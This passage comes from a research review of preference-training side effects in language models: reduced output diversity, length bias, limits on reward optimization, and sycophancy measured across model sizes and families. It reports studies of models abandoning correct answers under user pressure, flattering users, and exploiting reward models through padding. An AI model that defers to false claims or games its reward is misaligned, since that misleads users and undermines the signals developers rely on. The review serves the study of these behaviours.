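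RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but made no meaningful difference on the third measure. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Increasing the KL penalty reduced variety further. A strong enough penalty restores the starting model's variety in the exact solution, so these training runs probably stopped well short of that solution.

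Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment on five sizes of OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. They compared each model just before and just after RLHF, which isolates the effect of RLHF at each size. The table gives their measure of how much outputs differ in meaning, where 0 means no difference.

| | 125 million | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
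| Same post, supervised | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Same post, RLHF | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Different posts, supervised | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Different posts, RLHF | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

When the models summarized one post many times, RLHF reduced the variety of their summaries by about the same amount in the four smaller models (0.32 to 0.35) and by slightly more in the largest (0.39). That difference may not come from size, since the team tried fewer training settings on the two largest models. Across summaries of different posts, the reduction shrank from 0.10 in the smallest model to zero in the largest, whose summaries were as varied as the supervised model's.

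The two smallest reward models picked the better of two summaries only about half the time, no better than guessing. Training against them still removed as much variety as training against the more accurate ones. RLHF can evidently make answers more alike even when the reward model has learned almost nothing about what people like.

### Base and tuned models at 8 and 70 billion parameters

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared larger models on games where a predictable player loses. They tested the Llama 3.1 base models and four tuned versions of each, including Tülu 3 checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, the opponent played whatever beat the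 model's most likely move. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score about 71 in hide and seek and 0 in rock paper scissors.

| | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −18.2 | 6.2 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
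| After preference training (DPO) | −50.0 | −30.2 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Added effect of preference training | −31.8 | −36.4 | −9.5 | −12.7 |

After preference training, the larger model still did better than the smaller one in both games, although the training lowered its scores slightly more. The differences between the drops are small, and two sizes can't establish a trend. The developer's training recipe can also matter more than size. Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant did much worse at hide and seek with 70 billion parameters (−38.0) than with 8 billion (−13.0), the reverse of the Tülu pattern.

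Results for random numbers depend on whether models are asked for one number or several. When West and Potts requested a single whole number from 0 to 10, tuned models strongly favored 7, and the 70-billion-parameter models were less uniform than the smaller ones. The larger base models were also less uniform, so preference training can't be the only reason for the trend. When West and Potts requested ten numbers at once, the larger tuned models were much closer to uniform than the smaller ones, although they repeated numbers less often than chance would.

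### Sameness in finished assistants

The best-known evidence that larger models give less varied answers comes from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 1,100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a riddle, and drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 finished assistants. A classifier trained on the team's own judgments grouped answers together if a user who had seen one would gain little from another. A story retold with new character names, for example, doesn't count as a second story. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs.

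The paper also reports a score called utility, which combines variety with quality. A separate reward model rates each new kind of answer from 1 to 10, and repeats score zero. Later answers count for less because fewer users would keep asking.

| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
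| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The paper's claim that larger models are "often" less diverse is accurate, but there are exceptions. The Gemma 2 models support it best, since all three come from one release and the number of distinct answers falls with each increase in size. The Llama models show a broad decline with two reversals, and they come from three different releases. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65).

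*NoveltyBench* includes no base models, so it measures how similar a model's answers are but can't show how much of that similarity preference training added. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models but had the lowest utility in its family. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters, neither the smallest nor the largest in the family, had the highest.

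Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 real user requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models once wrote identical mottos for a social media page. The main results cover the strongest or largest models of each family, so they don't show how similarity changes with model size. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and shared training data could explain the similarity just as well as preference training.

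Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores need a better baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and often a style, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which suggests that some of the sameness is real. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much.

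Schaeffer and colleagues also labeled 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 newer models, according to what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and many other comparisons appeared much less often. "Time" was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this result exaggerates the general lack of diversity. Their criticism also matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model that keeps to one format more reliably could get lower diversity scores even if its ideas vary just as much.

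### Wording, ideas and usable ideas

Variety helps someone choosing among answers only if the answers are good. Suppose a small model writes ten story ideas, of which six are distinct but only three are coherent. A larger model writes ten coherent ideas, of which four are distinct. The small model's output is more diverse, but the larger model gives the user more ideas that are both distinct and coherent.

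Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured this difference with 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. Only programs that ran without errors counted, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test input, even if their code differed. They also used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity. They compared base models with versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, at 7 or 8 billion and at 70 billion parameters.

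Preference-trained models produced a greater number of distinct working programs than either supervised or base models. Their working programs were more repetitive than those of supervised models, but preference training increased the number of working programs enough to outweigh this. The usual finding that preference training reduces variety is therefore correct for variety among good answers, but it can be misleading about how many different good answers a user will get.

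The same study shows that results on size can conflict because measures of variety treat quality differently. For stories, larger models were slightly less varied than smaller ones when the judge ignored quality (by 0.20 standard deviations), but more varied when quality counted (by 0.53). For programs, the larger models' advantage when quality counted was smaller (0.26), and it was not statistically significant among preference-trained models alone. The *NoveltyBench* result and this one can both be right, since the first counts all distinct answers and the second gives little or no credit to bad ones.

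For stories, usable variety increased with size far more in base models than in tuned ones. That is consistent with tuning adding less usable variety to larger models, which already write coherent stories without it. But the comparison is rough, because each figure is relative to the spread within its own group of models. For programs, Shypula and colleagues found that models with around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient, per parameter, at producing unique working ones.

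In newer models, the effect of preference training on output diversity can depend heavily on the earlier training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety of meaning on 15 tasks at each stage of two versions of OLMo 3 7B. In the Think version, which reasons before it answers, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO only another 4%. In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. The Think model had learned from the answers of only two other models, which probably left DPO little variety to remove. If developers train the larger models in a series on narrower data before the preference stage, that difference in data will make the added effect of preference training look smaller in those models.

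Wording and meaning moved in opposite directions in some of these tests. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety came from removing errors, which doesn't hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

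Human raters' taste can push preference training toward familiar text. In four small poetry contests that West and Potts ran with 70-billion-parameter models, readers always rated a base model's poem the most original but never rated one the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This agrees with the finding in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators prefer typical text. The contests used only one model size, so they can't show whether this taste affects larger models more.

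### Can users get the variety back?

A model may give the same answer by default even when it can produce many good ones. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, then choosing one at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." In the original creative writing experiments, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, and the gain was larger for more capable models.

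If that pattern holds generally, larger models can produce more varied answers than they do by default. *NoveltyBench* reports results consistent with this. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when their earlier answers were left in the conversation and they were asked for a different one. Instructing a model to be original helped much less.

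The probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with just asking for many answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to the request raised coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8% for the smaller model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for the more capable GPT-4o. Two models are too few to overturn the original trend, but that trend may depend on the task or on what the method is compared with.

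Switching off the Think model's reasoning didn't restore variety in its answers, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fully solve the problem. Asking for alternatives is a different intervention, so its success doesn't conflict with this result. But most people ask a question once and read one answer, so the default matters most for them.

### Longer answers

Preference training can also make answers longer, for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues describe length as one of the surface features that remain when a reward model reduces many human values to a single score. Adding words is easier than improving the reasoning, so training tends to lengthen answers first.

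Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They compared answers of similar length before and after training. Suppose short answers score 1 and long answers score 2. If training changes the mix from 80% short to 80% long, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, although neither the short nor the long answers have improved. If each group also improves by 0.1, the total gain is 0.7, and only a seventh of it is independent of length.

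*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* found that longer answers accounted for most of the increase in reward in the three settings it studied. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning in the judged quality of answers. The problem came mainly from reward models, which had learned a bias toward length from the preference data. These results are strong evidence that length can drive the gains from preference training, but they don't show whether larger models are more or less affected.

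A judge that favors long answers can also distort comparisons between models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in answer length. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction when the length difference is set to zero. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of about 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to longer answers, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The correction brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers.

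Length control can also unfairly lower a model's score. A better-informed model asked whether two medicines are safe together may need more words to mention a dangerous dose or an exception for people with kidney disease. If the judge prefers the answer for that content, the regression may still attribute part of the preference to length. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models know more that is worth including. A length-controlled win rate also measures an answer's quality apart from its length, so it doesn't show how much padding the answer contains.

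Excess length is better defined as the share of an answer that an editor can cut without losing anything. If an editor can cut a 300-word answer to 180 words this way, 40% of it was padding. To find a trend with model size, researchers would need to measure this share before and after preference training in several models of one family.

The evidence on model size is indirect. Rafailov and colleagues found that length predicted DPO's implied reward best in the smallest of their three models, but they didn't measure padding. Kirk and colleagues observed that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, but they treated this as a complication in measuring diversity and didn't report how it changed with model size.

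Reasoning models are also difficult to measure because they write long working before the answer. They often learn to write this working by imitating other reasoning models and through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so its length may have little to do with human preferences. Karouzos and colleagues removed the working before measuring diversity, and studies of verbosity need to do the same. Otherwise, a larger model that writes less working but pads its answer more might appear less verbose, because its total word count could still fall.

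## More preference data and longer training

Developers can scale up preference training without enlarging the model, by collecting more comparisons or training for longer. Gao and colleagues found that longer training against a fixed reward model eventually lowers the gold reward. More comparisons delay this decline by making the reward model more accurate, but the improvement is slow. They can also teach a model an unwanted habit more thoroughly.

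### How much optimization the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, gives a formula for how slowly. The largest possible gain in gold reward over the starting model grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the developer lets the policy move from the starting model.

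The formula comes from picking the best of many candidates. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve. The best of 10 random answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. For large n, the advantage grows like √(2 log n). Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of about log n, so a divergence of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations.

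The number of comparisons also limits the gain, however large the KL budget is. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the developer has no evidence about the quality of any others, so the gain can't exceed the gain from picking the best answer in the data.

Only a fraction p of those answers will be relevant to a new prompt, so the data support a KL budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. The table uses an invented value of 1% for p.

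| Comparisons | KL budget the data support | Largest gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 million | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 million | 13.8 | 5.3 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the budget, whatever the value of p. Doubling the budget from 6.9 to 13.8 takes a thousand times as many comparisons and raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

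To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded its highest average gold reward across the different numbers of answers.

A curve based on √(log M) explained 97–99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √M explained 80% and a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well as the predicted √(log M) curve, so the experiment is stronger evidence for a sharp slowdown in gains than for the square root.

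The team also made the labels noisy by drawing each one at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed about a third of them. The predicted curve still explained about 95–96% of the variation. But the team used no human labels and trained no policy. The curve also covers only the best result the data allow, so it doesn't predict how far gold reward falls when a developer trains past that point.

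### Longer training and more prompts

In 2024, Hou and colleagues found diminishing returns from longer training. They collected more than 200,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and tested the policy as training went on. The reward rose steadily, while scores on mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then barely changed. This could have happened because the policy was exploiting the reward model or because it had reached the limit of its ability.

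Answers also got longer during training, especially with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Writing out more steps can help with mathematics, so the extra length isn't clear evidence of padding.

Adding prompts can even make the result worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell when the researchers raised the amount of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They suggest that good prompts are scarce.

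More data kept improving Hou and colleagues' reward models, which they trained on solutions to as many as 11,000 mathematics questions, with up to 40 solutions each. But for the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than adding solutions to the same questions. Aouad and colleagues' formula counts every comparison equally, and their experiment added comparisons by adding new prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same few prompts would probably see a smaller gain than theirs.

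### Sycophancy from harmless-looking comparisons

None of these experiments could reveal a bias in the preference data themselves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, measured how one such bias changed as the number of comparisons grew. It used the unjudged pairs from OLMo 3 7B's preference stage, which always treat the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from Qwen3 0.6B.

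The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The user then challenged each answer without naming an alternative, for example by asking "Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model abandoned its correct answer.

| Pairs used for DPO | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
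| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

OLMo 3's full preference stage, with about 260,000 pairs from several sources, reached 31.6%. Roughly 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to match it. Sycophancy grew along nearly the same curve as the model's success at giving the preferred answers higher probability. Each run went through its pairs once, so runs with more pairs also trained for more steps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

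The rise also depends on the kind of challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training, so DPO could raise that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Blank and colleagues could find hardly any pairs that teach sycophancy, which makes it hard to fix the problem by removing them. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A human auditor reading these pairs would probably conclude that they discourage sycophancy.

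The team then tried to use the model's internal activity to find the harmful pairs. They ranked pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected answers resembled the change that DPO had made to the model. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy, although in earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%.

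The results by number of pairs help explain the failure. At least 65,000 of the dataset's 125,000 Qwen pairs remained after filtering, along with many pairs that GPT had judged. If every Qwen pair contributes a little to the habit, the remaining pairs are nearly enough to produce the full effect.

The best predictor of sycophancy was which models had written the answers. On this test, Qwen3 32B gave in more than 20 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, cut sycophancy to 0.6%. Accuracy also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give its answer in the required form, so swapping the labels isn't a practical cure.

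Preference data does not always have this effect. Tülu 3 8B's own preference stage, which used pairs judged by GPT, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. All the models they trained had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether larger models pick up the habit from fewer pairs.

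### Training before the preference stage

Longer training before the preference stage doesn't steadily increase sycophancy either. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* followed 30 lines of models from pretraining to release. Each model read a short moral account, such as one by someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers supplied a verdict as if the model had already given it. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. The score was how many percentage points more often the model switched its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

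OLMo 3 7B's score rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added text containing instructions and answers to the pretraining data. K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in readily at its earliest available checkpoint and showed no lasting trend across 53 checkpoints. Apertus 8B's score stayed between 8 and 26 points throughout pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, then rose from 10 to 27 during supervised fine-tuning. These results suggest that the kind of data matters more than the length of training, though developers often changed both at once.

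The score typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some model lines and falling in others. The score also counts cases where the user persuades the model to drop a wrong verdict, so it isn't a pure measure of sycophancy.

Preference data are also a small part of what a model learns from after pretraining. Yang and colleagues scored the training data of three model families by how strongly the data activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. In two of the families, supervised and preference data had similar average scores, but the supervised datasets were far larger. A high score doesn't prove that a dataset causes sycophancy, but the small share of preference data may help explain why Perez and colleagues saw little change with more reinforcement learning.

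### Noise and bias

More preference data reduces the effect of noise, meaning random errors such as a tired rater's slip, because these average out over many comparisons. It doesn't remove bias, which pushes comparisons in the same direction, so collecting more of them only measures the bias more precisely.

Suppose a policy starts out agreeing with users' false beliefs 20% of the time, and β is 0.25. The reward model estimates the reward for agreement from how often agreeing answers win comparisons. The table shows the policy's rate of agreement after training, with a range for reward estimates one standard error lower or higher.

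| How often raters prefer agreement | With 100 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no bias) | 10–36% | 19–21% |
| 60% (biased) | 36–74% | 54–58% |

More data return the policy to its starting point if the raters are unbiased, but make a large increase in sycophancy almost certain if they are biased. This is the finite-data version of Shapira and colleagues' result that raters' bias remains even with unlimited comparisons.

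More data can also amplify a bias indirectly. Aouad and colleagues' formula supports a larger KL budget when there are more comparisons, so a developer might reasonably weaken the KL penalty. If the developer lowers β from 0.25 to 0.2, the policy trained on biased comparisons ends at about 65% agreement instead of 56%.

Human preference for longer answers shows both the benefit and the limit of more data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labeled by readers' votes. The votes somewhat favored longer answers, and the reward models at first favored them even more. Early in training, one model agreed with the votes in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had.

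With more data, accuracy kept improving on pairs where the shorter answer won, and the models relied less on length. Larger models also relied on it less. But even then, length predicted the models' choices better than it predicted the votes. More data corrected part of this excess reliance on length, but it didn't penalize the models for matching the preference for longer answers in the votes themselves. That preference may be partly justified, because longer answers can be better.

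Models of every size also got better at spotting when a well-written answer contained errors or missed the question, which are the kinds of flaws that policies exploit. However, *WorldPM* found that more data did not improve results on tests of raters' overall taste.

Bias toward agreement also varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared how often people preferred the more validating of two answers with how often they preferred the less validating one. When users made invalid moral claims, the more validating answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena votes but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

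Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the question expresses. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, though the two datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, having other people judge the answers would reduce sycophancy more than collecting more votes from the same users.

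## Comparisons across model families

The studies that cover the most models compare finished assistants from many companies, so they measure how strong a side effect is but not how much of it preference training added. In the studies of factual questions, larger models are usually more likely to keep a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Sycophancy about personal matters shows no clear trend with size. Both results are hard to interpret because large and small models often also differ in age, training and knowledge.

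### Resisting wrong suggestions

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 finished open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on about 42,600 factual questions. Most had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two Llama 4 models had a larger total but used only 17 billion at a time. Each model answered every question without a suggestion, then after a user suggested the right answer, and then after a user suggested a wrong one. The suggestions were worded in 21 ways.

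Larger models abandoned fewer correct answers after a wrong suggestion. In most families, they also adopted correct suggestions more often when their own answer was wrong. They were apparently better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, which greater knowledge would make possible. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

When a model's first answer and the user's suggestion were both wrong, the model still switched to the right answer about 10% of the time. This rate of self-correction showed no consistent trend with model size. That isn't surprising, since a larger model has already used its extra knowledge in its first answer, and a wrong suggestion adds no useful information.

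The flip rate probably understates how much larger models improve. Averaged over all 14 models, a wrong suggestion overturned 12% of correct answers to the easiest questions and 44% of correct answers to the hardest. Suppose a small model correctly answers 100 easy questions, and a larger one correctly answers those plus 50 hard ones. If both flip at these rates, the small model's overall flip rate is 12% and the larger model's is 23%, even though they flip equally often on the questions both can answer.

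### Weaker evidence on advice and praise

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on personal advice, moral judgments and statements containing unsupported assumptions. It presented each item in eight versions, including one that asked for reassurance and one that mentioned distress, and recorded whether the model sided with the user in each. The score is the share of pairs of versions that led to different verdicts. If a model sides with the user in two of the eight versions, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, so the score is 0.43.

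The 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest average score, but scores varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so size alone explains little in that range. The score measures sensitivity to wording, so a model that flatters the user in all eight versions gets zero, the same as one that never does. The largest model's behavior therefore varied least with wording, but it may not have been the least sycophantic.

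*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) studied a related question by having 13 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters play characters who were more or less agreeable. Nine of the models were significantly more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. The effect was strongest in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and was not significant in the smallest or largest model.

The steepest fall with size comes from a study of only six models. *SycoPhantasy* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested vision models with 450 million to 8 billion parameters on 173,810 computer-generated portraits of fantasy characters. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how well a portrait matched a written description, and gave reasons. A rating counted as sycophantic if it was at least 70 but the reasons confirmed less than 30% of the description's details, with distinctive details weighted more heavily.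 The sycophancy rate was 22.3% for the smallest model and 8.5% for the largest. The lowest rate was 6.0%, for a model with 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the rate and the logarithm of model size was −0.96.

That correlation depends heavily on the smallest model. The other five all have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and among them the correlation is about −0.71, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. A second measure, the average gap between a model's rating and its evidence, had no statistically significant relationship with size even across all six models.

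The test also measures unsupported praise more than deference, since no user expresses an opinion. The prompt limited the reasons to fewer than 40 words, while the descriptions were 150–250 words long, so a careful but brief model could score as sycophantic.

### Size and training generation

Each of the six vision models comes from a different developer, so differences in training could explain part of the trend. Training can matter a lot even among models from one developer. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) measured resistance to false premises in five Qwen models from three generations. The measure compares the model's internal scores for starting its answer with "No" and with "Yes". It is roughly how much more the scores lean towards "No" when the user's premise is false than when it is true.

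| Model | Parameters | Resistance to false premises |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 2.59 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 billion | 6.42 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13.09 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 13.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 19.34 |

Resistance seems to grow with model size, because the larger model scores higher within both Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that it grows with the logarithm of size, but their smallest model belongs to the newest generation and their largest to the oldest, and the two models with 4 billion parameters differ in resistance by a factor of two. A line through all five models rises by about 5.8 for each doubling in size, compared with 3.8 within Qwen3.5 and 5.6 within Qwen2.5, so mixing the generations probably exaggerates the trend somewhat.

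The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was better than the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at rejecting false premises, but worse at standing by its own answers. When users challenged correct answers to 30 factual questions, the Qwen3 model gave in 60% of the time and the Qwen3.5 model 37% of the time. In the smaller model, giving in to challenges and correcting false premises depend on some of the same neurons. When Liu and colleagues disabled 20 of these neurons, the model stopped giving in but also corrected fewer false premises.

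### How pooling can reverse a trend

Mixing families can even reverse a trend, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose that sycophancy rises from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 60% at 8 billion in an older family, and from 20% at 30 billion to 30% at 200 billion in a newer one. Within each family, it rises by 11 or 12 points for every tenfold increase in size. But a single line fitted to all four models falls by about 12 points per tenfold increase, because the larger models come from the family with less sycophancy.

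The downward trend is still useful for choosing among these four models, since the larger ones are less sycophantic. But a developer who plans to train a larger version of a model with the same recipe should expect sycophancy to rise.

An analysis can avoid this mistake by giving each family its own starting level and estimating one shared slope. In the example, that slope is a rise of about 12 points per tenfold increase in model size. This method needs at least two sizes from some of the families, so it can't be used on the six models in *SycoPhantasy*. De Marez and colleagues treated size, family and tuning as separate factors across their 56 models. They found that larger tuned models resist factual pressure better, and their analysis supports this more convincingly than a single pooled line would.

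Family averages can also mislead, because models in the same family can differ widely. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models and found average sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral, 30% for Gemma and 12% for GPT. Yet Gemma 2 9B had a rate of 8.1%, lower than the GPT average. The study also found lower sycophancy in models that score higher on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, but this comparison covered only 12 models. All eight closed models had rates of 17.5% or less, so the trend may partly reflect how their developers train them.

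### When the stronger model gives in more

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) found more sycophancy in a stronger model on hard problems. The test, GSM8K-Hard, consists of the 100 problems with the longest solutions in a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, the user gave a wrong answer and claimed to have calculated it. A model's answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the user's. GPT-3.5 gave no sycophantic answers and GPT-5.1 gave eight, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. GPT-5.1 also answered 76% of the problems correctly, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5.

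The order reversed on a broader sample of 500 problems, most of them easier. The fairest comparison comes from runs in which a second model reviewed each answer and could send it back for another try.

| Sycophantic answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, no review | 0% | 8% |
| Hard problems, with review | 0% | 3–4% |
| Broader sample, with review | 24–32% | 0.2–0.4% |

The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the paper also reports 0% for GPT-3.5 on the broader sample, apparently with the same review method. Without review, GPT-3.5 adopted the user's wrong answer 68–87% of the time on that sample, and GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time. However, GPT-5.1 was instructed to trust its own working over the user's hint.

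Chang's explanation is that a model needs skill to justify a wrong hint on a hard problem. Accepting a hint can take skill, as when a user says the answer is the same as for the previous problem and the model has to find that answer. But the hints in this experiment were plain numbers that any model could copy. In the failures that Chang examined, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its final answer anyway, without needing to justify it. GPT-3.5 may have lost track of the hint during a long calculation and ended up with some other wrong number.

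The result is therefore better evidence that sycophancy depends on difficulty than that it requires the ability to rationalize. It is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because it comes from two commercial models released years apart and OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.1.

### Ignorance and deference

A model may also accept a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, rather than to please the user. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated these two causes in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* by first asking each question without pressure. They then challenged the model's answer in four ways without naming an alternative, for example by saying that most people disagree. The table gives results for three models on 100 exam questions in each of six languages.

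| Without pressure, then after a challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then switched | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Right, then kept its answer | 18% | 37% | 61% |
| Wrong, then switched | 42% | 24% | 14% |
| Wrong, then kept its answer | 8% | 11% | 6% |

The gap between models depends on how a study counts sycophancy. If every switch counts, Llama's rate is 74% and Qwen's is 52%. If only switches from right answers count, as a share of all trials, the rates are nearly equal at 32% and 28%. But Llama gave fewer right answers to begin with, and it switched from 64% of them, compared with 44% for Qwen and 23% for GPT-5.4 mini. This last measure is the best for deference because it covers only cases where the model had answered correctly on its own.

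More than half of Llama's switches started from a wrong answer. Across the three models, 40–45% of switches from a wrong answer ended in the right one, so counting those as sycophancy would penalize a model for correcting itself.

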